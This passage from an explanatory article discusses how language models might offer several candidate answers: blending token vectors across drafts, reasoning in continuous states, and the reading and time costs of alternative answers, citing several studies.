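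0.5 × v(Lyon) + 0.3 × v(Lille) + 0.2 × v(Nice)

where v is a token's vector. The model then computes one next-token distribution for all three drafts, which might favour "Rhône" even for the draft about Lille. To limit such mix-ups, the method uses statistics about short word sequences to judge which tokens fit which draft.

Reasoning in continuous states delays the choice of tokens. While the model reasons, the program feeds one of the model's internal vectors back in as the next input, instead of a token. The vector can in principle represent several possibilities at once, so the model doesn't have to continue as if one of them were true. But the final answer has to be in tokens. If the evidence still favours Lyon when the reasoning ends, the model will write "Lyon", and the reader won't see the other possibilities.

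### The cost to the reader

A reader who asks for five story openings may be able to use them all, but a reader who asks for a birthplace can use only one answer and has to find out which is right. With the lists that Zhang and colleagues tested, a reader would have to check 400 lower-ranked answers across 100 questions to find the right answer to about 12 more questions.

Alternatives can be useful even if the reader doesn't check them. Reif and colleagues cite a study by Swoopes and others in which people trusted a single response too much, but seeing several helped them understand that the output was partly random. To understand that, readers would only need to know that the samples disagreed. The alternatives have to come from sampling, though, because Qwen2.5 72B often listed other possibilities even when its own samples were unanimous.

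Longer answers also take more time to produce and read. In tests by Kirchhof and colleagues, summaries of 20 samples averaged 219 characters and took 4.5 seconds, while greedy answers averaged 105 characters and took 1.6 seconds. When every sample repeats the same error, the reader may take the agreement as confirmation.
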